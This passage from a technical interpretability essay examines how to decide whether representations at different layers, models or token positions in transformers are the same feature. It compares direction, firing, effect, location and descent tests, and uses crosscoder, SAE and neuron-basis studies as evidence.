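So $(1,0)$ carries $x$ before the layer and $(0,1)$ carries it afterwards. The cosine between these directions is 0, so the same-direction test treats them as unrelated. But the activity along each is exactly $x$, so the firing correlation is 1. Their effects also match. Adding $\alpha(1,0)$ before the layer changes the state to $(x+\alpha, 0)$, which the layer turns into $(0, x+\alpha)$. Adding $\alpha(0,1)$ after the layer gives the same state, so the later layers produce the same outputs.

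A researcher who kept projecting onto $(1,0)$ would see $x$ before the layer and zero after it, and might report that the model had discarded the information. Real models seem to do something similar. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found signs that feed-forward blocks pass on many features with little change but along a different axis.

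The opposite disagreement is just as easy to build. Suppose the layer's attention block also brings in a value $y$ from an earlier position, high if the earlier passage was in French, and puts it in the entry that the layer has just cleared:

$$(x,0) + x(0,1) - x(1,0) + y(1,0) = (y,x)$$

The vector $(1,0)$ before the layer and $(1,0)$ after it have a cosine of 1 because they are the same vector. But its activity is $x$ (truth) before the layer and $y$ (language) after it, so the firing correlation is 0 if truth and language are independent in our texts. Adding $\alpha(1,0)$ before the layer gives an output of $(y, x+\alpha)$, as if the statement were truer. Adding it after the layer gives $(y+\alpha, x)$, as if the earlier passage were more French.

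Two directions can also fire identically but have different effects. If a layer stores $x$ in both entries, as $(x,x)$, and later layers use only the first, then activations along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a correlation of 1. Steering along $(0,1)$ does nothing, even though a probe on the second entry would be perfectly accurate.

Two perpendicular directions in the same layer can have the same effect but different firing. Adding $\alpha(0,1)$ *before* the layer that moves $x$ gives $(x,\alpha)$. The layer reads only the first entry, so the output is $(0,x+\alpha)$, the same as when steering with $(1,0)$. Yet no text ever activates $(0,1)$ at that point. The same-effect test comes closest to the idea that a vehicle is whatever the processing is sensitive to, but by itself it can pick out a direction that the model never uses. Comparing full functional roles requires both the firing and the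 effect.

### When a cosine is a fact about the model

The cosine of 0 in the example came from the particular axes used to write the state. Elhage and colleagues used rotations of the residual stream to show that the choice of axes is arbitrary, so we need to know which comparisons give the same result when the axes change.

Multiply every state in the stream by an invertible matrix $M$. To compensate, replace each matrix $W_{in}$ that reads from the stream with $W_{in}M^{-1}$, and each matrix $W_{out}$ that writes to it with $MW_{out}$. A feed-forward block then computes

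$$M W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}M^{-1}\,Mh) = M\,W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}h)$$

which is $M$ times its old update. Added to $Mh$, this gives $M$ times the old next state, and the same holds at every layer up to the last, where the output matrix undoes $M$. The predictions are exactly what they were. Each neuron also receives the same input as before, because $M^{-1}M$ cancels, so the neurons fire as they did.

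Cosines don't generally survive. Let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This transformation leaves $(1,0)$ unchanged and sends $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$. The cosine between the two directions rises from 0 to about 0.71, but the model's behavior stays the same. In a network like this, a cosine would mostly reflect our choice of coordinates.

Real transformers rule out most such matrices because they normalise the state before each block reads it. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, for example, use *RMSNorm*, which divides the state by its length, up to a constant:

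$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

For the compensation to work we now need $n(Mh) = M\,n(h)$, so $M$ must not change the length of any vector. Such a matrix is *orthogonal*, meaning that $M^\top M = I$, and amounts to a rotation or reflection. (We could also scale the whole stream by a constant, which affects no cosine.) It follows that

$$(Mu)\cdot(Mv) = u^\top M^\top M v = u \cdot v$$

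and cosines survive. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a study of how much of a model's weights an outsider can recover by querying it, contains proofs for networks with and without normalisation. Because RMSNorm makes the model's processing depend on lengths, lengths and angles in the stream are more than a convention.

However, after dividing by the length, RMSNorm multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. A rotation mixes the entries, so the gains would apply to the wrong numbers. If we fold the gains into the next weight matrix, any rotation is allowed. *QuaRot* (2024) does this to rotate models so that they can run with 4-bit numbers. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if we leave the gains where they are, we can only reorder the entries and flip their signs, provided that no two entries have the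 same gains throughout the network. Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries and so singles out the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Engineers can fold that subtraction into the neighbouring weights too, according to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026).

Could we choose a different rotation at each layer? If the state entering layer $l$ is $M_l h_l$ and we want the next one to be $M_{l+1}h_{l+1}$, the layer has to add

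$$M_{l+1} f_l(h_l) + (M_{l+1} - M_l)\,h_l$$

The second term is needed because the skip connection carries the old state forward unchanged, so it arrives in the old frame. The term vanishes when the two matrices are equal. Otherwise, the layer would have to add a transformed copy of its input at full length, which its blocks generally can't do because normalisation has already removed the length. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) gives blocks their own rotations to compress a model, and it has to modify the skip connections to do so. The equations in *ARO* (2026) confirm that in an unmodified transformer, the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one rotation.

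The layers of one model therefore share a frame, so the cosine between a direction at layer 5 and a direction at layer 20 has a definite value. But the direction that holds a given content may still change between layers, just as $x$ moved in the two-dimensional example even though the frame stayed fixed. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites work by Bhattacharya and Kolli, who measured this kind of movement directly by splitting each step from one layer to the next into a rigid rotation and a remainder.

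### Frames in different models

A raw cosine between directions in two separately trained models is meaningless. We can rotate one model's internal coordinates without changing its behaviour, and by choosing the rotation we can give the cosine between a direction in one model and a direction in the other any value we like. Sweeney proves that knowing what the models compute can't solve this problem. Suppose a rule matched the axes of models A and B using only their outputs. Rotating B doesn't change its outputs, so the rule must give the same match as before, even though the correct match has rotated with B.

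Researchers therefore have to align the frames using activations. They usually run both models on the same texts and find the rotation that brings one model's activations closest to the other's. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, each trained from different random starting weights. The fitted rotations looked like random draws. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with about 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

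Two tests also gave very different results on McCann's networks. SAEs trained on each network had closely matching directions, with an average best cosine above 0.9 at the intermediate layers. But when McCann ran one network's SAE on another network's activations, the correlation between each latent's activity in the two networks averaged 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the layer. Aligning the frames raised that average to 0.25 to 0.44.

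The high cosines are puzzling because, if the frames differ by a random rotation, even the best match among several thousand unrelated directions should have a cosine below about 0.2. The dictionaries may resemble each other partly because of how they were trained, for instance if they started from the same random numbers. Whatever the cause, these cosines are poor evidence that the networks learned the same features.

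A rotation isn't always enough to match two models' activations, either. Sweeney found that the best rotation between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate training runs, accounted for only about 15% of the variance in new activations.

Fine-tuning begins with an exact copy of the parent model, so the two start in the same frame. The training loss wouldn't correct a drift in the copy's axes, because every rotated version of a model has the same loss. The axes seem to move very little over a short fine-tuning run, but they can move a great deal over a long training run. McCann compared one Pythia network at step 3,000 with the same network at step 143,000. An SAE transferred from one to the other reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess, but applying a rotation recovered most of the lost accuracy.

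The descent test should help here, since two neighbouring versions differ less than the first and the last. Sweeney tried it on fine-tuning runs that started from the same base model. Before each run, Sweeney shuffled the entries of the residual stream, flipped some of their signs, adjusted the weights to match and recorded the changes so that the results could be checked. A program then had to match the entries in one run to those in another. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it matched 60% of entries correctly when it compared only the finished versions, and 91% when it followed each run through versions saved every two steps.

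A few bad steps can ruin a whole chain of matches, though. In one run of a different model, Llama-3.2-1B, the program matched 728 of 750 steps perfectly, but two bad steps close together scrambled nearly all of the 2,048 entries, and by the end only 0.3% were matched correctly. The entries hadn't moved during training, so keeping the original numbering would have scored 100%.

The tests make different demands, so some of them aren't available for every comparison:

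| Test | Two layers of one model | Parent and fine-tuned model | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Well defined | Meaningful while the frames agree | Undefined until someone aligns the frames |
| Same firing | Well defined | Well defined | Well defined if both can run the same texts |
| Same effect | Well defined | Well defined | Well defined if both predict the same text tokens |
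| Same location | Applies to entries of the stream but not to neurons | Well defined | Numbering is arbitrary |
| Descent | Doesn't apply | Well defined if someone saved the versions in between | No shared history |

### Neurons as fixed addresses

The same-location test is the only one of the five that needs neither a threshold nor a sample of texts. But the locations used to seem uninteresting, because single entries of the residual stream are arbitrary and single neurons often respond to unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon.

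Neurons form what interpretability researchers call a *privileged basis*, unlike the entries of the stream. A feed-forward block computes one number per neuron and applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, so rotating the numbers before this step and rotating them back afterwards can change what the model computes. Suppose the function sets negative values to zero, so that it turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2},0)$, which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$.

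As *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out, we can renumber the neurons in each feed-forward block independently without changing what the model computes. The division into neurons is a fact about the network, but a neuron's number is just a label, so neuron 300 in one model has no special connection with neuron 300 in a separately trained model.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think earlier studies underrated neurons partly because they measured the feed-forward block's output, which is already a vector in the stream and has no privileged axes. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block instead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb should be "have" and not "has", and looked for a small set of neurons that could preserve the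 model's choice when they fixed all the others at their average values. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, roughly the same number of units as with SAEs. With the block's outputs, the sets had to be about 100 times larger.

Within one model, a neuron's fixed index is enough to decide many cases of sameness. The neuron reads the stream with the same weights at every token position, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes what it adds as its activation times one fixed vector. The test needs no similarity threshold, so a series of near matches can't lead from one type to another as it does on the paint chart. The index can also be followed through training without extra work, whereas Arora and colleagues note that learned dictionaries are hard to carry from one version of a model to the next.

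However, researchers who work with neurons tend to subdivide them when counting. Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two token positions as two units, so a neuron active at four positions would count four times. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because a negative activation adds the opposite vector. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job, but says the figure depends on what we treat as one thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, go further. In effect, they apply a functional-role test within a single location, grouping a neuron's activations by what drives them and how later neurons use them. Most of the neurons they studied have a single dominant group,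 but one that usually concerns Colorado has a rare second use for tornadoes.

A neuron's activations can also seem unrelated when compared by the inputs that trigger them, but the same when compared by their effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap described a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

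They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. Both this result and the evidence from Lindsey and colleagues that features change direction between layers could be true, because a vector can keep its effect while the model moves a value from one vector to another. In the two-dimensional example, $x$ moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, yet adding $(0,1)$ has the same effect before or after the layer.

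Training is a harder case for the index. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". It is the same vehicle throughout by location and by descent, but its firing changed so much that someone who saw only its earliest and latest versions might not guess they were connected. Fine-tuning may change neurons less, since Shone and Dunlap report that it reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

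An index also doesn't help much when no single neuron carries the content. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The problem may be worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each text token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If the vehicle is a group of neurons, no single index identifies it. When further training adds neurons to the group, we again face Mace's question about the boundaries of engrams.

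## The same feature at several layers

Researchers who follow a feature through the layers of one model mostly use the same-direction test or the same-firing test. Lindsey and colleagues contrasted the two when they introduced the crosscoder, a learned dictionary that covers several layers at once. In earlier work by Zeyu Yun and colleagues, a feature is the same at two layers if it has the same direction at both. In a crosscoder, it is the same if it is active on the same data, even if its direction changes from layer to layer.

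Both tests are well defined here because the layers of a model share a frame. Studies of real models have found that a feature can change direction between layers, and that a model can use the same direction differently at different layers, so the two tests can disagree.

### One direction for every layer

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted a single dictionary to the states from all 12 layers of BERT, an early transformer from Google. They reasoned that skip connections carry earlier vectors forward, so the same directions should turn up at many depths. They wrote every state $x$, whichever layer it came from, as

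$$x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon, \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary's directions, $\alpha$ holds their activations (mostly zeros) and $\epsilon$ is a small error. To see where in the network a direction matters, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer. These averages changed smoothly with depth. Yun and colleagues took this to mean that the model carries a strong early feature all the way to the end, with gradually declining weight.

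Their direction 30 shows that the same-direction test can miss a change in content, in this case from a word to one of its meanings. At the bottom of the network, the direction's strongest activations came from the word "left" in several senses, including a left hand and the left wing of a party. A few layers up, they came only from the verb, as in "the mob eventually left". Yun and colleagues checked this on texts with hand-labelled parts of speech. At layer 0, the direction was on average no more active for the verb than for other uses. At layer 4, its activation alone separated the two about as well as a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

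Another direction's activations changed more across layers. At layer 8, it responded to measurements given in two units, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". At layers 4 and 6, its strongest activations also came from football divisions and from film credits with the actor's name in brackets. Yun and colleagues describe the brackets and numbers as parts from which the later pattern develops. It could equally be a direction for brackets that the model reuses for another purpose. We can't tell which from the dictionary, because each entry has only one direction, which is assumed to be the same at every layer.

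Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, applied the same idea to more recent models, mainly the Pythia family. They trained a single SAE on all layers, treating each layer's state as a separate training example. States at adjacent layers pointed in similar directions, more so in larger models. They therefore expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

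Across 10 million text tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on a single prompt, most were active at only one. To measure this difference, Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance of the layer at which a latent is active. For example, a latent might be active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. The layer then has a mean of 6 and a variance of 9 over all its tokens, but a variance of 0 on any one token. If the latent were equally active at both layers on every token, the variance would be 9 in both cases.

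The latents in Pythia were much closer to the first case. On average, a latent's variance over all text tokens was 54 to 88% of the variance for all latents pooled together, so most latents ranged over much of the network. But on a single text token, a latent's variance was only about 1 to 10% of its overall variance.

This seems to conflict with the idea that a model writes a vector into the stream once and carries it along. The model might instead move the value to another direction, which would switch off the first latent. To test this, Lawson and colleagues used the *tuned lens*, which learns a map from each layer's states into the format of the last layer's. If the change of direction were the whole explanation, latents should have stayed active across layers once the states were converted. Latents were active at somewhat more layers on a single text token after the conversion, but the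 overall pattern was similar.

The SAE may be partly responsible. It kept only a fixed number of the largest latents for each state, usually 32. State vectors grow longer with depth, and the researchers rescaled them before training, so a vector that never changed would become a shrinking part of the state. Its latent could drop out of the top 32 even though the model could still use the vector.

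### One latent with a direction for each layer

A crosscoder removes the requirement that the direction stay fixed. Let $a^l(x)$ be the state at layer $l$ for a text token $x$. The encoder adds up evidence from all the layers to produce one list of activations:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{enc}\, a^l(x) + b_{enc}\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each layer then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that layer's state from the shared list:

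$$\hat a^l(x) = W^l_{dec}\, f(x) + b^l_{dec}$$

Latent $i$ therefore has a single activation $f_i(x)$ on each text token but a separate direction $W^l_{dec,i}$ at each layer. Training minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert a^l(x) - \hat a^l(x) \rVert^2 + \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \lVert W^l_{dec,i} \rVert$$

A crosscoder's loss works like an SAE's loss summed over layers, except that the penalty on an active latent also grows with the total length of its decoder vectors. A latent that helps to reconstruct only layers 5 to 8 will therefore tend to have very short decoder vectors at other layers.

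The design assumes the same-firing rule, so it can't test it. Each latent has only one activation value per token, so it can't be on at layer 3 and off at layer 9. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design and dropped it partly because it couldn't show how a feature's activity changes from layer to layer. They also doubted that one list of features should describe a position at every layer, since early layers may mostly encode the word itself and later layers its context.

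Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had the lower loss, which indicates that much of the activity at different layers is linearly correlated. But it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most latents' decoder vectors were longest at one layer and shorter before and after it, and many tapered off gradually over most of the network.

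The decoder directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they still changed substantially, even across layers where the vectors stayed long. Some latents kept nearly the same direction in the layers where they were strong, while another was present throughout the model but changed direction rapidly.

To find out where new directions come from, Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the residual stream before a feed-forward block and on the vector that the block adds. The encoder received only the stream before the block, but the decoders were trained to reconstruct both. The latents fell into three clear groups: those that appear only before the block, only in its output, or in both.

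One latent in the output-only group responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its inputs each responded to one such word, so the block had apparently computed a more general feature from specific ones. The latents relevant to persistence are those that appear in both the block's input and its output. Their input and output directions were only weakly aligned on average, which is the evidence that blocks pass features on in a different direction.

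A relay needn't clear the old vector, though, as the layer in the two-dimensional example did. Suppose instead that a value $x$ starts along a direction $e_0$ and that each of $n$ blocks adds a copy along a new perpendicular direction without clearing anything. The stream then contains

$$x\,(e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_n)$$

and the cosine between $e_0$ and this combined direction is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. That is 0.71 after one block and 0.33 after eight. A researcher who estimated the best direction afresh at each layer would find that it had turned by about 70 degrees. Yet the original vector would still be in place, and a probe along $e_0$ would still read $x$.

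### Which layers a latent depends on

Lindsey and colleagues judged a latent's reach by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, think that this is misleading, because decoder lengths show which layers a latent helps to reconstruct and not which layers its activation depends on. They set the state from one layer $\ell$ to zero at the crosscoder's input and measure how much the latent's activation $z_i$ changes:

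$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell(x))}{z_i(x)+\epsilon}\right|\right], \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

Here $M_\ell$ is the operation that removes layer $\ell$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio $c_i$ is the latent's *functional coherence*. With eight layers, it ranges from 1 when the latent depends on a single layer to 8 when it depends equally on all of them. If removing one layer changes the activation by 90% and removing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the ratio is $1.6/0.9$, or about 1.8.

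Demou and colleagues trained standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of each of four models. In Pythia-410M, functional coherence averaged about 2, while the same ratio calculated from decoder lengths was above 7. A typical latent helped reconstruct nearly every layer, but its activation came mostly from one or two.

They blame the design's independent weights for each layer, which do nothing to encourage a latent to represent the same thing throughout, and its loss, which doesn't penalise relying on a single layer. Their version, the fmxcoder, replaces the independent weights with a low-rank factorisation, which builds every latent's weights at all layers from a smaller set of shared components. During training, it also blanks out each layer's input at random, 5% of the time in the main experiments. It must still reconstruct every layer, so a latent that depends on one layer fails whenever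 that layer's input is missing.

With both changes, functional coherence roughly doubled, but factorisation alone didn't raise it. Reconstruction error was 25 to 50% lower than with standard crosscoders. Demou and colleagues also asked another language model to judge which latents represented a meaningful concept. On Gemma2-2B, the number of such latents rose from 405 to 3,319. Latents with high functional coherence responded to things like US states and cities, or verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying". Those with the lowest scores responded to digits and closing brackets.

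However, the score measures the crosscoder and only indirectly the language model, because Demou and colleagues remove a layer from the crosscoder's input after the language model has run as usual. Suppose a model carries a truth value equally clearly at all eight layers. The encoder could read it from only one of them, giving a functional coherence of 1 for a feature that is present at every layer. Blanking out layers during training teaches the encoder to use several layers, so a higher score partly reflects that training.

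The classification results also suggest that good latents needn't depend on many layers. On Pythia-410M, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.4 for the standard crosscoder and 65.0 for separate SAEs. Factorisation raised it to 74.3 without increasing functional coherence. Adding the random blanking increased coherence but lowered F1 to 68.1.

Demou and colleagues give a good reason not to treat a long decoder vector as proof that a feature persists. A latent for digits in one of their fmxcoders took its activation almost entirely from one layer, yet had substantial decoder vectors at most layers. Knowing that a token is a digit helps predict the model's state at every depth, including whatever later layers compute about quantities or dates. The later decoder vectors may reflect those computations, in which case the latent would be active on the same data throughout,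 but its decoder vectors would represent different things at different layers.

### Directions from labelled examples

Other researchers choose a concept in advance and estimate a direction for it separately at each layer. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for risk-taking. They built steering vectors in nine ways, including from instructions to take or avoid risks, the model's own choices in a card game, and descriptions of thrill-seeking people. In four models with seven to eight billion parameters, they compared each vector with its counterparts at other layers of the same model. The absolute cosine was about 0.5 for layers two apart and close to chance for layers eight apart.

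One direction was much more stable, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. Kocielnik and colleagues had built it by averaging the model's states over its own responses, whereas most of the others came from the last text token of the prompt. How fast a direction appears to rotate may therefore depend on which tokens researchers read the states from.

They also report that the directions rotate from layer to layer, but the relations between them stay similar. When they compared the directions from two different methods at the same layer, the kind of material the methods used explained 60% of the variation in cosine, and depth explained 4.5%.

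If a single rotation carried every direction from one layer to the next, the cosines between directions within a layer would stay the same. That would be a good reason to treat the later directions as the same vehicles in a new orientation. The most stable relation was that directions from different kinds of material were nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence of a rotation, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Within some kinds of material, the directions became more alike over the first half of the network, which a single rotation could not have caused.

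Concepts that resemble each other to varying degrees would be a harder test. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the geometry of 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable across layers, especially from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

Henry's own study measures how easily one could tell, from the state at layer $l$, whether a sentence expresses a concept such as credibility or negation. The measure is

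$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A^{(l)} - \bar h_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(l)}\big)}}$$

where $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the average states for sentences with and without the concept, and the denominator measures the spread within the two groups. Plotted against depth, this curve often has several peaks. Henry calls the stretch of layers around each peak a *concept allocation zone*. Across 35 models and seven concepts, there were on average 2.2 zones per concept.

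When a concept had a shallow peak and a deep one, the directions at the two peaks had an average cosine of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The model might have two encodings of credibility, or one that gradually rotates, and Henry says that the data are not enough to tell which. Both directions had a cosine of only about 0.02 with the vectors of relevant words, which did not support the study's prediction that the shallow direction would track individual words and the deep one meanings built from several words. Confirming that prediction would have favoured two encodings with different contents. Henry reports that none of the framework's seven predictions was confirmed.

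In a companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry measured the change within zones for 17 concepts in 29 models. The mean cosine between the direction at the start of a zone and the direction at its end was 0.285. Estimation error alone would have left it at about 0.970, so the change isn't just noise. But Henry estimates each layer's direction independently, so "rotation" here means a difference between separate estimates, not the observed turning of a single vector.

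Even when the cosine is low, the original vector may still be present. If all the updates in a zone are perpendicular to the difference between the two groups' average states at its start, that difference is still there in full at the end. A cosine of 0.285 would then mean that the total difference had grown to about 3.5 times its original length. If the layers had cancelled the old vector completely, the cosine would be 0. Partial cancellation can also leave a cosine above 0, so the cosine alone can't distinguish it from perpendicular growth. A researcher would also need to compare lengths to see how much of the original difference remains along the original direction.

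Some studies have found much less change between layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for several kinds of prompt cue, each taken from a different layer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the vectors came from layers ranging from 12 to 41 but had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. A fourth was unaligned with the rest. *Angular Steering* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that feature directions don't depend on the layer, and it steers in one fixed plane throughout the network. But its own measurements show the direction shifting smoothly within that plane.

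*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that an analogy direction has cosines above 0.95 between adjacent late layers in a Gemma model and a Llama model. It interprets this stability as a sign that the models have switched from computing the concept to passing it on. Steering worked best in Gemma just before the stable layers, but the evidence is only that the output contained three keywords, compared with one or two when steering at other layers.

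Henry's results also count against such a clean division. Probes taken just after a zone did better than probes at its peak in 69% of cases, but they did better than probes at other layers of similar depth in 53%, which is about chance. The directions had not always stopped changing either. Where another layer followed the zone, the average cosine with the direction at that layer was 0.828.

Cosines between neighbouring layers can also make a feature's direction look more stable than it is. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so after five such turns the same way in one plane, the first and last directions are roughly at right angles, even though each closely matches the next.

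### Matching separate dictionaries

Researchers who train a separate SAE for each layer have to match the latents afterwards. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) pairs the latents of two SAEs by comparing their encoder and decoder weights, without running any text through the model. This applies the same-direction test both to what a latent detects and to what it contributes. Match quality depends on how the SAEs were set up, and matching becomes harder when more than about 100 latents are active at once. One-to-one pairing also gives every latent a partner, even when its feature first appears in the later layer, so researchers still have to decide which matches are good enough.

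*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev et al., 2025) describes a way to look for the earlier latents that a latent comes from, by multiplying the decoder of the earlier layer's SAE by the encoder of the later layer's. If $d_i$ is the vector that latent $i$ adds at the earlier layer and $e_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ detects at the later one, the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ measures how strongly the first would activate the second. This is closer to a causal test than comparing two decoder vectors is, but it assumes that the earlier vector reaches the later layer unchanged. In the two-dimensional relay, the product is 0 even though the later value comes entirely from the earlier one.

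The newest method addresses this by including the layers' own processing in the training. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (November 2026) trains the latents at each layer to predict the latents at the next, starting from the model's output and working backwards. If later layers process two states in the same way, giving them separate latents would do little to improve the predictions. This is similar to the same-effect test, but a latent can help to predict the next layer's latents without causing them.

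### One vehicle that moves, or two with the same content

Suppose a model encodes whether a statement is true along a direction $u$ at layer 10 and along a perpendicular direction $v$ at layer 20. On every text, the activation along $u$ matches the activation along $v$. We could say that one vehicle has moved, or that two vehicles carry the same content.

The first description requires at least that the model turns one vector into the other. A researcher can test this by adding $\alpha u$ at layer 10 and recording the change that reaches layer 20:

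$$h_{20}(x \mid h_{10} \leftarrow h_{10} + \alpha u) - h_{20}(x)$$

If the layers in between move the value from $u$ to $v$, this change should point along $v$.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on steering vectors trained to improve reasoning, with a separate vector for each layer. The change caused by an early vector was nearly perpendicular to the later layers' own vectors, and the alignment fell quickly with distance between layers, so the early vectors were not simply turning into the later ones. The paper concludes that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms, but warns that perpendicular vectors can still cause the same behaviour. Vectors trained to improve reasoning may combine many features, so the result is weak evidence about a single feature such as truth.

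If adding $u$ does produce $v$, we still need to know whether later components treat the two vectors differently. Suppose the model has copied the value and left the original in place. Every component after layer 20 then receives both vectors. A neuron with input weights $w$ responds to them according to $w \cdot u$ and $w \cdot v$, so some neurons may read only the original and others only the copy. In that case, there are two vehicles with the same content, like Lois Lane's two concepts of one man. A researcher could check this by deleting each vector in turn after layer 20 and comparing the effects on the output.

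If the model clears $u$ when it writes $v$, no later component normally receives both. Placing $u$ where $v$ should be would probably have little effect, because the later weights read a different direction. That result would only show that the value has to be in the right place for the weights that read it, which is not enough to conclude that there are two vehicles. It is fairer to compare $u$ at layer 10 with $v$ at layer 20.

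Adding $u$ may have effects that adding $v$ can't, because a neuron at layer 15 can respond to $u$ but not to $v$, which doesn't exist yet. The same problem arises for a vector that never changes direction. If it is present from layer 5 to layer 20, adding it at layer 5 gives it 15 more layers to act on than adding it at layer 20. A test that required all effects to match would therefore count a new representation at every layer. The test is more useful if it compares only the effects on components that come after both states. An unchanged vector then passes automatically, because at layer 20 the same vector reaches the same weights. If $v$ replaces $u$, the two pass only if their effects on those later components match.

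Under this version of the test, if the model moves a value and clears the original, I would count one vehicle, provided that nothing in between uses the value for something else. When copies remain and different components read them, counting two is more accurate.

Henry's removal experiments give some evidence about which situation is common. Deleting a concept's direction just after a zone reduced the separation between the two groups by 66% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for a random direction. Part of this reduction is guaranteed by definition, because the deleted direction is the one that separates the groups at that layer, but how much of it persists to the final layer is informative. No single zone accounted for the whole signal, as we would expect if models contain partial copies at several depths.

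Henry found that deletion had much the same effect at any layer after the concept had formed in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, but that the effect depended more on the layer in Qwen and Gemma. In Gemma-2, deleting a single direction had only a weak effect, but replacing whole activations recovered the concept almost completely. The representation there may be spread over many directions, in which case following one of them from layer to layer would miss most of it.

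How to remove a feature depends on whether the model moves it or copies it. If the model moves a value and clears the original, deleting $u$ at layer 10 also prevents $v$ from appearing at layer 20, but deleting $u$ at layer 20 has no effect because the value is by then stored along $v$. If the model keeps both copies, deleting either one at layer 20 leaves the other for later layers to read, so the behaviour may continue even though a probe along the deleted direction no longer detects the feature.

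## The same direction at different token positions

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, but it uses the same weights at every token position. If a direction is active in layer 10 at the third and ninth text tokens, the same neurons and attention heads receive it at both positions. The feed-forward block therefore adds the same update at any two positions where it receives the same state.

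In many current models, position matters only in attention, where what a head reads from an earlier position can depend on the distance.

The researcher in the counting puzzle therefore has a better reason to treat her four token positions alike than to treat her three layers alike. Within a layer, she can reasonably count one type of vehicle with four instances.

A direction that is active at two token positions may concern something different at each, just as two identical "wet paint" signs refer to different objects if one hangs on a bench and the other on a door. At a given position, the direction's activity might concern the word there, an earlier word, the sentence so far, the person speaking or the text that comes next.

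### One sentence, position by position

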